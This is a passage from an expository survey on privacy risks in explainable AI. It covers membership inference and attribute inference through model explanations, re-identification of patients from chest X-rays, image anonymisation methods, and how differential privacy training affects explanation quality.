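The results for Food 101 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because the model classified about 96% of new images correctly, yet its gradients still revealed almost one in ten training-set members. Good performance on new data is therefore less reassuring about privacy than the founding study suggested.

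These percentages are based on half the candidates being members. If an attacker instead checked a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, an attack that finds 9.3% of members would correctly name 93 people and wrongly name 999 of the other 999,000. Fewer than one in ten of the people named would be members. The attack is most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person was in the data.

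Huang and colleagues compared their attack on CIFAR-10 with a strong attack that uses the loss. The loss-based attack found 5.4% of members, while theirs found 9.3% without needing the correct labels. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that explanations add nothing once the loss is known. But the comparison, which they call a brief proof of concept, covers one model and one type of explanation. They also left open whether combining the two signals would work better still.

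Training with differential privacy brought their attack close to random guessing.

### What researchers have catalogued

In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) screened 1,943 studies from 2019 to 2024 and kept 57 that described a privacy risk of explanations or a way to reduce one. They divide the risks into intentional and unintentional leakage. Unintentional leakage comes from faults in training, such as overfitting, or from the content of an explanation, such as a person's record shown to someone who should not see it.

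Intentional leakage covers four kinds of attack: membership inference, reconstructing data about individuals, copying the model, and inferring facts about the training data as a whole, such as the ratio of men to women. The reviewers found no published attack of the last kind that used explanations. The other three had similar numbers of studies.

Reconstruction includes guessing a sensitive attribute of the person an explanation is about, so the person at risk is again the applicant. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, inferred race and sex from attributions even when the developers had left both out of the data. Across four datasets, the average F1 score, which combines precision and completeness and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex. Attacks using explanations worked better than attacks using predictions, and using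 both brought no further improvement.

In the review, decision trees were more vulnerable to membership inference than black-box models, and so were simple models that researchers had fitted to imitate a black box and explain it. This complicates the case for readable models, which Douglas would require for fully automated decisions. If the result holds generally, a bank that switches to a readable model may give applicants better reasons for its decisions but also make it easier to find out which former borrowers were in the training data.

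### Which methods leak, and what it costs to harden them

Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. Their attacker sees only the explanations, not scores or predicted labels. They also tried to "harden" each method by searching for settings that leaked less or, if it had no adjustable settings, by cutting off extreme attributions, setting weak ones to zero and adding random noise. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, before and after hardening, for six of the methods.

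| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | GTSRB, before | GTSRB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 45.4% | 14.2% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.1% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 43.5% | 15.9% |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

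LIME and SmoothGrad, which had seemed safe in 2019, leaked heavily in these experiments. That counts against the conjecture that perturbation hides who was in the training data. The ranking of methods is much less certain. SHAP leaked a great deal here but little in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, who used a gradient-based approximation. A developer could not safely pick a method from either table without testing it on their own model.

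The high figures also depend on generous assumptions. In the main test, the attacker already holds part of the training data, and the reported results are the best of 20 runs. An initial test used the standard approach, in which the attacker's examples of members and non-members come from the same source, and found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members. The attack became powerful when the non-members came from a different source. An attack model trained this way may partly learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, which is easier than identifying members. When the attacker had none of the training data, the attack still found about 5% of members on CIFAR-10 for most methods. With a shadow model of a very different design, the attack failed completely for three methods and improved slightly for three others.

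According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, hardening cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. They measured usefulness by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is desirable, but a letter that gave every applicant the same reason would be perfectly stable and uninformative. They also considered measuring how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, but dropped that measure because its values differed wildly between methods. The experiments therefore show that hardening can make this attack much less effective, but not that people can still use the hardened explanations.

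Even by the researchers' own measure, whether there was a trade-off between privacy and stability depended on the dataset. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and has a setting for whether to multiply the result by the input. Turning this setting on improved both privacy and stability on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it improved one and worsened the other. The researchers prioritized stability on all three datasets in their published results, although the other setting would have leaked less on CIFAR-100. An engineer at a company would face the same choice, and might well leave the default in place without knowing there was a choice to make.

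### How much of this applies to a bank or a hospital

The Adult model looks most like a credit model of those in these studies, because it uses ordinary facts about people and has only 104 inputs after conversion. Its gradients did not reveal who was in the training data. A score with twelve criteria, such as SCHUFA's new one, should be even safer if the company has fitted it to data on millions of people. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the original study measured average accuracy and could have missed a few very exposed people. The Texas results are a warning for hospitals, because the attack succeeded on sparse records, and a model that uses thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes has records of that kind.

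An attacker also needs access that the refused loan applicant does not have. To test whether Anna's record was in the training data, he must know what it contained, perhaps including her balance on the day she applied years ago. He must then submit it to the model and receive an explanation. The strongest attacks also require similar data and enough computing power to train shadow models. An applicant who uses her right to an explanation gets one letter about herself and cannot ask the bank to explain the model's decision on Anna. An online service that explains its answer to any record a customer submits is far more exposed. The previous section described one exception, an attack that needs only a pool of released counterfactuals. Researchers are still developing attacks through explanations, including *XposedMIA* (2026), which appeared in November.

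How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker sees. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that attackers can combine explanations with the model's predicted probabilities. But when Ben Hmida and colleagues reran the attack by Liu and colleagues, which uses the loss as well as the explanation, it found between 3.8% and 4.1% of members on CIFAR-10 with each of the seven explanation methods. The results would probably have varied more between methods if the attack had relied mainly on the explanations. A company that publishes exact probabilities may already reveal much of what an explanation could, so withholding explanations may add little privacy.

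If a bank otherwise tells applicants only "accepted" or "refused", the explanation may be the main source of leakage. But the attacks on attributions used a complete list of precise numbers, about 150,000 per image in the work of Huang and colleagues. A letter that names income and account balance as the two main reasons for the decision contains almost none of that detail, and it leaves out nothing the applicant would have used.

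## Medical images explained by showing similar patients

Suppose a diagnostic system examines a chest X-ray and reports an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). To support the finding, it shows the radiologist four X-rays of earlier patients with the same diagnosis. Researchers call this a case-based explanation. It works like the bank's comparison with Anna, but it shows the inside of other people's bodies.

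*Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations* (Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to find such images. A neural network trained to detect cardiomegaly reduces each X-ray to 1,024 numbers just before producing its output. The system then retrieves the stored X-rays whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. When a radiologist ranked small sets of images by similarity, this method's rankings were closer to hers, on average, than those of a method that compared whole images.

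Doctors are used to reasoning from earlier cases. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) note in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* that clinics often already have systems for retrieving similar images. According to Allana and colleagues, most people also find examples easier to follow than feature attributions. Examples can also reveal a system's mistakes. If a system reports a collapsed lung and every similar X-ray it retrieves shows a chest drain, the radiologist may suspect that the system has learned to recognise the treatment instead of the disease.

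The earlier patients gain nothing from this, and their X-rays and diagnoses are health data. Hospitals usually delete the names before they reuse images. The protection this gives depends on whether anyone can still identify a patient from the image.

### Recognising a patient from a scan

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person (*Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*). They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. On 100,000 new pairs, half of them from the same patient, the network was right 95.55% of the time. Its AUC was 0.994, meaning it would score a random same-patient pair higher than a random different-patient pair 99.4% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

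A version of the network still recognised 86% of pairs of images taken of the same patient twelve years apart, and new diseases made almost no difference. Heat maps suggested that it relied on anatomy, especially the shape of the lungs and ribs.

The network also wrongly matched 1.8% of the pairs from different people. Someone who compared one X-ray with 100,000 others would therefore get about 1,800 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In 99.6% of searches, the top result came from the right patient, although this assumes that the collection contains another image of that patient. As evidence that the method works at scale, the 2026 paper *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* cites later work by Macpherson and others that reached 97.6% on more than a million X-rays.

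Brain scans have the same problem. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) warns that brain features can reveal identity even after software has removed the face from a scan. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, developed patient identification for a harmless purpose, to catch X-rays filed under the wrong patient.

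To identify someone, an attacker needs an X-ray with that person's name on it. A radiologist looking at four unnamed chest X-rays will not normally recognise anybody, but an insurer with an old X-ray on file might find a match. The insurer would then learn whatever accompanies the matching image, such as a diagnosis or the name of the hospital. Patients with repeated X-rays are the easiest to match, and they often have the most sensitive information to protect. *LAPIS* (Paul, Shovo and Sidibé, 2026) reports signs of disease in 50% of the ChestX-ray14 images of patients with repeated X-rays, compared with 26.7% for patients with only one.

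### Hiding the patient but keeping the disease

One remedy is to alter the image before anyone sees it. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021) require that a person can still make sense of the altered image, that nobody can identify the patient, and that the signs of disease remain. They tested existing methods on 1,795 images of irises from 115 patients, some of whom had glaucoma. They checked whether one neural network could identify the patient in each altered image and whether another could detect glaucoma.

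| Alteration | Original patient recognised | Another patient recognised | Glaucoma accuracy | Glaucoma F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | – | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Strong blurring | 19.4% | – | 75.6% | 32.5% |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9% | 15.3% | 77.1% | 32.8% |
| Swap with a random patient's identity | 0.5% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.2% |
| Average of six swaps, same diagnosis | 2.6% | 14.4% | 86.2% | 78.8% |

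The accuracy figures look better than they are because about 24% of the images showed glaucoma. A program that always answered "no glaucoma" would be right about 76% of the time. With strong blurring, accuracy was no higher than that, and almost one patient in five was still recognisable. Swapping identities protected the original patient but exposed the person whose identity replaced theirs. Averaging several swaps gave the best compromise, although it removed the exact features of the original eye.

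Montenegro and Cardoso then tried to separate identity from disease. Their network, an encoder *E*, turns an image into three lists of numbers, which represent the patient's identity, the medical features and everything else. A decoder rebuilds an image from the lists. During training, the network replaces one list, *i*, with the matching list from another patient's image and tries to minimise

*Σᵢ [(Eᵢ(other) − Eᵢ(new))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Eⱼ(original) − Eⱼ(new))²]*.

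The first term is small if the new image has taken on the replaced features, and the second is small if everything else has stayed the same. To anonymise an image, the system replaces the identity list with an invented one rather than another patient's, which would expose that patient.

They tested this on chest X-rays, half of which showed pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The share of images in which a network recognised the original patient fell from 77.2% to 10.6%. The same network had matched 14% of unaltered images to an unrelated patient, so 10.6% is below its usual rate of false matches. Accuracy in detecting the disease fell only from 81.7% to 78.4%.

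That loss is small, but only neural networks measured it. A network may still detect fluid in an altered image that has lost a detail a radiologist would want to see. The 2021 study had already warned that preserving an image's classification does not guarantee that every feature relevant to the diagnosis is preserved.

The identity test was also easy to pass because the network had not been trained on altered images. Paul and colleagues trained their attackers on such images. They tested several methods meant for publishing whole collections of X-rays, including PriCheXy-Net, which slightly warps the anatomy. Its developers had reported that it cut the AUC for recognising patients from 0.818 to 0.577. In the new test, the best attacker reached 0.826 when matching an altered X-ray to a different X-ray of the same patient. Paul and colleagues attribute the gap to this change of task, since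 the original test matched each altered X-ray to the one it was made from. But their retrained attackers still reached 0.784 on the original task.

Their own method, LAPIS, takes the part of an image's code that best distinguishes patients and replaces it with a mixture from two other people. It reduced the AUC for matching different X-rays from 0.974 to 0.791, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A classifier trained on the altered images had an average AUC only 0.012 lower than one trained on images that had passed through the same encoder and decoder unaltered. For emphysema, the AUC was 0.034 lower, possibly because the alteration smooths away the disease's faint, diffuse texture.

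The method in *Generative Medical Image Anonymization Based on Latent Code Projection and Optimization* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) adjusts each image separately to balance identity protection against usefulness. An adapted version scored 0.869 in the same test. *Hide Identity, Preserve Pathology* (Akhter, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, with an AUC of 0.47 for identification and 0.78 for diagnosis, and clinicians checked the images. A hospital would still be wise to test the method against retrained attackers before relying on it.

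I don't expect any method to remove the conflict entirely, because some features both identify the patient and show the disease. For example, the shape of the heart helps a network recognise a person, and radiologists also examine it for signs of cardiomegaly. Altering an image to hide that shape completely would also remove the evidence needed to explain a diagnosis of cardiomegaly.

### Patients who never existed

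Campos and colleagues use artificial images instead of altering real ones. They trained an image generator on a hospital's chest X-rays and used it to produce 1,000 artificial ones, half with cardiomegaly. For each artificial X-ray, one network found the most similar real X-ray, and a second judged whether the two seemed to show the same patient. The researchers deleted the 161 artificial images for which the second network judged that they did. The diagnostic system picks its examples from the remaining 839.

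One radiologist assessed the results. She agreed with the intended diagnosis for 53 of 75 artificial images (70.67%) and 19 of 25 real ones (76%), and found the two kinds about equally relevant to the cases she was examining. The experiment was so small that a different judgement on one real image would have changed the second figure by four points.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not prove anonymity. The generator may have copied a patient whom the checking networks failed to recognise. Methods with a mathematical guarantee still had difficulty producing images large enough for a doctor to interpret.

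An artificial example is also weaker evidence. A real X-ray comes with a patient history, and later tests may have confirmed the diagnosis, whereas an artificial one has the diagnosis the researchers specified when generating it. A radiologist can use it to see what cardiomegaly typically looks like, but not to learn what happened to a patient like hers.

### Naming the signs instead

A system can also explain a diagnosis in the terms doctors use, without showing other patients' images. For a suspected melanoma, it might report a blue-whitish veil and streaks. To build such a concept-based explanation, developers collect images with and without streaks and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. If moving an image's numbers slightly in that direction raises the melanoma score, streaks count towards the diagnosis.

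Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, tested whether these explanations make membership inference easier, using models for skin lesions and for diabetic damage to the retina. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, concept-based explanations made the models up to 16% more vulnerable than attributions did. In that setting, however, the images from outside the training data came from a different collection, which makes the attack easier, as it did in the tests by Ben Hmida and colleagues. When all the images came from similar sources, the attacks barely worked, and Lucieri and colleagues call the added risk negligible in practice.

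The explanations were less impressive, with the concept detectors right about 69% of the time on skin images and 64% on retinal images. But a dermatologist who reads that a lesion has streaks can at least check her patient for them, without seeing anyone else's data.

### Who is looking

The treating doctor has the strongest claim to see real scans. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule lets hospitals use records for treatment, which includes treating another patient, according to the health department's guidance. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data, but Article 9 allows it when necessary for medical diagnosis under a duty of professional secrecy. The article does not explicitly require the diagnosis to be the data subject's own. A hospital would still have to justify showing a real scan if an artificial one would work as well, and it has no reason to display the name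 or the exact date.

So the conflict is fairly mild inside one hospital, but it becomes sharper when the images leave. Campos and colleagues want doctors to share examples with patients and with other hospitals, partly to build a more varied collection. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) explores generated examples for hospitals that train a model together but cannot exchange images.

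American hospitals can share records more freely after de-identifying them. One way to do this is to remove a list of identifiers that includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". The list does not mention X-rays, and hospitals have long treated them as safe to share once names are removed. The experiments on recognising patients make this practice harder to defend.

A patient who asks about her diagnosis has no general right to see other people's scans, and she rarely needs to. Her doctor can point to her own X-ray and explain that her heart takes up 58% of the width of her chest, and that anything above about 50% usually counts as enlarged. If a comparison would help, a textbook picture or an artificial image is normally enough.

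Regulators need to know how often a device is wrong, and they can learn little about that from four well-chosen examples. They look instead at test results, including results for different groups of patients. They can inspect confidential records where necessary, while totals are enough for the public.

The American, Canadian and British device regulators take a similar view of audiences in their joint guiding principles, which MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) sets out for Britain. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American version, lists health professionals, patients, administrators, payors and governing bodies among the relevant audiences. Developers should give each the appropriate level of detail, in plain or technical language. They should also describe the training data, disclose which groups of patients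 it represents poorly, and explain the model's "logic" when this information is "available and easily understood". The principles are not binding and do not discuss the privacy of the patients whose data trained the device.

An American statute of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on the software, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software that analyses medical images generally still counts as a device, as the training organisation CITI Program points out, so showing similar cases would not usually be enough to exempt it.

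The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the statute in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The same doubt applies to explanations that show similar scans, because a doctor with a patient in distress may not have time to compare five X-rays.

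In September 2026, a British national commission published recommendations on medical AI, including public access to safety information and staged authorisation of new models. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares staged authorisation to learner drivers' L-plates. Members of the public who took part in the commission's research wanted to know when and how AI is used in their care, which a hospital can tell them without showing anyone's scan. The recommendations are not yet law, and Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* said that a formal government response would follow.

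### Explanation or tested accuracy

Some researchers would put explanation first in diagnosis. Diaz Ochoa and Marquardt (2023), in *Transparent machine learning in bio-medicine*, argue that even well-validated models can be dangerous if they are opaque, because patients vary and may differ from those in the training data. A model's test accuracy is an average over many patients, so a doctor can't use it alone to judge whether the model is reliable for one of them. If a system trained mostly on adults examines a child and can find only adults to compare her with, the doctor can see that its result may be unreliable.

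One argument for relying on tested accuracy is that explanations can be unreliable. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites experiments in which many explanation methods failed to reflect the model's actual logic. In others, researchers changed an image imperceptibly, and the explanation changed while the model's output stayed almost the same. Similar cases can also mislead. A system that searches a large archive for enlarged hearts will nearly always find some, even when its diagnosis is wrong, and four convincing pictures may persuade a doctor to accept a diagnosis they would otherwise have doubted.

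Medicine has also long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Testing a diagnostic system requires patients' data too, but developers can publish the results as totals, so testing usually exposes patients less than showing their images does.

Testing seems the better requirement for allowing a system to be used, since similar scans can't establish how often it is wrong, however many are shown. Once a system has passed, examples can still help a doctor notice that a particular patient is unlike those in the tests. This is most useful for rare conditions, where privacy is also hardest to protect. A hospital may have had only two earlier patients with a child's unusual heart defect, and a doctor who has worked there for years may remember both.

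## Training with differential privacy and what it does to explanations

A hospital that shows doctors similar scans from earlier patients has to disguise those patients each time. It could instead protect them once by training the model with differential privacy, but some of the noise this adds may end up in the explanations.

### What the guarantee promises

A procedure *F* that involves chance is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set of results *S*,

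*Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D′) ∈ S] + δ*.

In the bank example, *F* is the training procedure, *D* might be the bank's loan records, and *D′* would be the same records without Anna's. *S* could be all the models that would refuse the applicant, and *Pr* is the probability that training produces one of them. The constant *e* is about 2.718. The privacy budget, *ε*, limits how much Anna's record can change that probability, so a smaller budget means stronger protection. *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the noise fails to hide her record (Manna and Sett, *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, 2024).

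Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in the data, and then sees the model. If *δ* is zero, seeing the model can multiply the observer's odds by at most *e^ε*. Even odds can therefore rise to at most *e^ε* to 1, which is a probability of *e^ε / (1 + e^ε)*. The table also shows the limit for an observer who starts with one chance in a thousand.

| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 0.1% |
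|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

With a privacy budget of 8, the guarantee alone rules out very little. But it limits the success of an attacker who knows almost everything else about the training data, and real attackers usually know much less. According to Manna and Sett, theorists favour budgets of 1 or below, while companies often go above 7. Google's guidance treats anything up to 10 as a practical compromise. Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that budgets in this range can work. With a budget of 8, their attack had slight success on one set of photographs and otherwise hardly beat guessing.

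Anything the bank computes from a privately trained model, including an explanation, has the same protection as the model, as long as the computation does not use the training records again. SHAP uses them again if its background data is a sample of the training set, so the records in that sample need separate protection.

Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If the loan records show that people with low balances often default, anyone who knows Anna's balance can infer something about her risk of default, whether or not her own record was in the data.

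### How the noise gets into the model

The usual method of private training changes how the computer adjusts the model's weights:

1. The computer draws a random batch of records. For each one, it calculates how the error on that record depends on the weights. The result is a list of numbers called the record's gradient, *g*. (The gradients that serve as explanations measure the effect of the inputs instead.)
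2. It clips each gradient, which means multiplying it by *min(1, C/‖g‖)* so that its length never exceeds a limit *C*.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the size of the batch.
4. It adjusts the weights and starts again with a new batch. Every round uses up some of the budget.

In a model with two weights, suppose Anna's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clipping it to a maximum length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). In a batch of 100, she contributes (0.006, 0.008) to the average. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added before dividing by 100, its standard deviation in the average is 0.01, which is enough to hide her contribution. In a batch of 10,000, the noise in the average shrinks to 0.0001, while a pattern shared by all the borrowers keeps its full size. Lenders with many records can therefore add more noise for privacy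 without hiding such patterns.

Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, and these tend to come from records the model predicts badly. Manna and Sett note earlier findings that models trained privately learn some classes less well than others.

Noise added during training can change an explanation even when it hardly affects accuracy. Suppose income and balance, measured on a common scale, are nearly equal for almost everyone in the training data. A model that gives each a weight of 0.5 produces almost the same scores as one that gives income 0.8 and balance 0.2. If noise causes training to produce the second model instead of the first, few decisions change, but income's share of a typical attribution rises from half to four-fifths.

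### A noisy rule or a noisy explanation

The bank can add the noise to the model or to the explanation. Suppose its ordinary model would require a balance of $14,000, and a privately trained one, because of the noise, requires $12,000. If the bank uses the private model, it can truthfully tell the applicant that she will get the loan once she has saved $12,000, though she won't know that the threshold is partly due to chance.

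If the bank keeps its ordinary model and adds noise to the explanation, it might tell the applicant she needs to save $12,000 when the model requires $14,000. She could save that amount and the bank would refuse her again. This is worse for her and legally riskier for the bank, because the Court of Justice requires controllers to explain the procedure they actually applied. The model also remains unprotected, so its scores can still leak information about former borrowers.

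### Private explanations of an ordinary model

An early attempt at private explanations came from Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*. Like LIME, their method looks for a simple linear rule that imitates the model near the applicant. It chooses the list of attributions *φ* that minimises

*(1/m) Σ α(‖x − z‖) (φ·(x − z) − f(x))²*.

*z* is the applicant's details, *x* is one of *m* comparison records, and *f(x)* is the model's decision on *x*. The weight *α* shrinks as the distance between *x* and *z* grows, so people unlike the applicant count for less. The computer searches for the best *φ* in small steps and adds noise to each step.

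Patel and colleagues tested the method on census data about 1.5 million people, 8.8 million film reviews and 12,156 pictures of faces. They measured how much less accurately the private explanation imitated the model than the best possible explanation did. When they cut the privacy budget from 0.1 to 0.01, this extra error grew about 22-fold on the census data and about sixfold on the other two datasets, but remained small in absolute terms. With a budget of about 0.1, the private explanations of film reviews shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words with ordinary LIME explanations. For the faces, explanations started to look meaningful at a budget of about 0.07.

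The bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of inputs and shrinks in proportion to the number of records. It is several thousand times larger for a hospital with 6,000 X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels than for a bank with a million borrowers and 12 inputs for each.

The budget also runs out. By simple addition, 1,000 explanations with a budget of 0.01 each use up 10. Tighter accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with every request. Patel and colleagues therefore reuse earlier answers. If a new applicant closely resembles a previous one, she gets the same explanation, which uses no extra budget. Otherwise, the search starts from the most suitable earlier explanation. In their tests, this method used most of its budget on roughly the first hundred requests. After 4,500 requests, they produced another 4,500 explanations using only the ones they had already released.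 These used no further budget but were less accurate.

The method has fewer earlier explanations to draw on when an applicant is unusual. Requests from sparse parts of the census data used more of the privacy budget than those from dense parts. Minorities may therefore get worse explanations, as they did when researchers made counterfactuals *k*-anonymous.

The method protects the comparison records but does little for people whose data trained the model. Patel and colleagues prove a guarantee for them too, but its privacy budget grows in proportion to the number of records, *m*. With 1.5 million records and a budget of 0.1 per explanation, it would be about 150,000, which is far too large to protect them.

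### Explanations of privately trained models

Patel and colleagues also trained differentially private models and explained those. With privacy budgets of 0.5 (the strictest), 2 and 10, the models classified 52%, 74% and 81% of film reviews correctly, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary model. On faces, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 51% at the strictest setting. For one face that every model wrongly classified as happy, the strictest model's explanation scattered influence across the whole picture, while those of looser models concentrated it on areas such as the lips. Random guessing would classify half the reviews correctly, so a model that is right 52% of the time has learned almost nothing for an explanation to show, and a scattered explanation describes it accurately.

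Manna and Sett studied a harder case, in which private training mostly preserved accuracy. They trained three kinds of neural network on 6,000 chest X-rays, divided equally between pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither. The networks were about 96% accurate when trained normally. They then trained them privately with six privacy budgets from 0.4 to 10, and accuracy was almost as high, except on healthy patients at low budgets.

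The researchers then compared explanations from the ordinary and private versions of each network, using images that both versions diagnosed the same way. They first checked whether each pixel counted for or against the diagnosis in both explanations, and an image passed if no more than 15% of its pixels differed. With Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, more than 45% of pixels differed, which is close to what chance would produce. A third method, Grad-CAM, failed on 30% to 40% of the images. Two other methods passed on every image, but at least one of them, the plain gradient or "saliency" method, could not fail because it reports only positive values.

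For the explanations that passed, Manna and Sett measured how similarly the two versions ranked the pixels that favoured the diagnosis, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average never exceeded 0.32. Results on a set of ordinary photographs were similar. They conclude that common explanation methods and privately trained models are incompatible.

The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The comparison treats the ordinary model's explanation as the standard, but a hospital that diagnoses patients with the private model needs an explanation of that model, which may differ and still be correct. The similarity between the two models' explanations was also low at every privacy budget, including 10, where there is relatively little noise. Two ordinary networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways if training starts from different random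 weights, so part of the gap may come from retraining rather than privacy. Comparing two ordinary networks would help separate these effects.

One of their figures is also puzzling. They report that agreement between the private and ordinary models' predictions exceeded 0.50 in only about 70% of cases. If agreement means the share of matching answers, this contradicts the models' nearly equal accuracy, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree at least 90% of the time.

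Still, the result should worry a radiologist. If two equally accurate networks highlight different parts of the same lung, the images cannot both show her what a sound diagnosis depends on, unless any one of several signs would be enough to make it.

Manna and Sett propose keeping the ordinary model and releasing only its diagnosis and a noisy heat map, which shows how much each part of the X-ray counted. They average the heat map over squares of 14 by 14 pixels before adding the noise. The doctors they consulted found the noisy heat maps useful at privacy budgets of 4 or more, and preferred those made with Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, the two methods that had done worst on private models. The noisy heat maps scored between 0.43 and 0.56 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical.

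However, this noise hides only differences of up to 16 pixels between two heat maps. Adding or removing one patient during training could change every pixel, so the budget of 4 does not limit what a heat map reveals about who was in the training data. Manna and Sett acknowledge that this arrangement gives the model itself no formal protection.

### Rewriting texts before training

Developers can also add noise to the records themselves. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) rewrote texts with three methods that each meet some version of differential privacy, then trained language models on the results. TEM replaces words one at a time, DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the text, and DP-BART adds noise to a numerical summary of the whole document and turns the noisy summary back into text.

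The researchers used 67,349 short extracts from film reviews, 60,000 news articles and 29,490 Trustpilot customer reviews. They trained five language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones or to sort the news by topic. They then explained the results with gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, and measured how faithfully the explanations reflected each model. Removing the words that a faithful explanation marks as important should make the model much less confident, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence almost unchanged.

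They combined faithfulness, *E*, with classification performance, *F1*, in a single score:

*score = α · F1 + (1 − α) · E*.

They published average scores for *α* = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Faithfulness alone can be calculated from these as *E* = (3*S*(0.25) − *S*(0.75))/2, where *S*(*α*) is the average score at *α*. The table gives *E*, averaged over the models and explanation methods, for the strictest and loosest setting of each rewriting method. Values run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

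| Texts | Original | TEM, strict / loose | DP-Prompt, strict / loose | DP-BART, strict / loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.30 / 0.64 |
| Film reviews | 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Trustpilot reviews | 0.46 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.41 |

Dhaini and colleagues report that privacy sometimes improved explainability. By this calculation, average faithfulness rose in four of the nine settings for news articles and fell in all nine for both kinds of review. Several other combined scores rose because classification improved. Dhaini and colleagues also say the gains were clearest where explanation matters most, but the setting they cite, *α* = 0.75, gives three quarters of the weight to classification.

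Even the gains on news are uncertain. With the original articles, scores varied widely between the five language models (a standard deviation of 0.20 at *α* = 0.25, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in the four better settings). A single model that trained badly on the originals could account for much of the difference. But explanations of news classifiers at least survived paraphrasing. Dhaini and colleagues suggest this is because an article usually contains several words that indicate its topic, so losing one does little harm. A nine-word extract from a film review, by contrast, may depend on a single adjective.

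The paraphrases also had a very weak formal guarantee. DP-Prompt's strictest budget was 118 for each token, which is a word or part of one. That budget caps an observer's belief at a figure that differs from 100% only after dozens of decimal places. Paraphrasing may still protect people against real attacks, but Dhaini and colleagues leave testing that to future work. TEM's budgets were much lower, at 1 to 3 per word, but they use a looser definition of privacy that gives less protection against telling apart words with very different meanings. The strict TEM setting cut faithfulness by roughly half in all three kinds of text.

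### Federated learning and compressed records

In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central computer, which combines them. Pi cites research in which differential privacy made explanations harder to interpret, while federated learning often made them easier to interpret. However, Manna and Sett cite work by Saifullah and others in which both techniques could make attributions noisy.

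Federated learning adds no noise, so it is less likely to blur explanations. But it only controls who holds the records, not how much the finished model depends on any one patient, so explanations of that model may still leak information about patients. Hospitals that want protection against this have to add differential privacy and accept its drawbacks.

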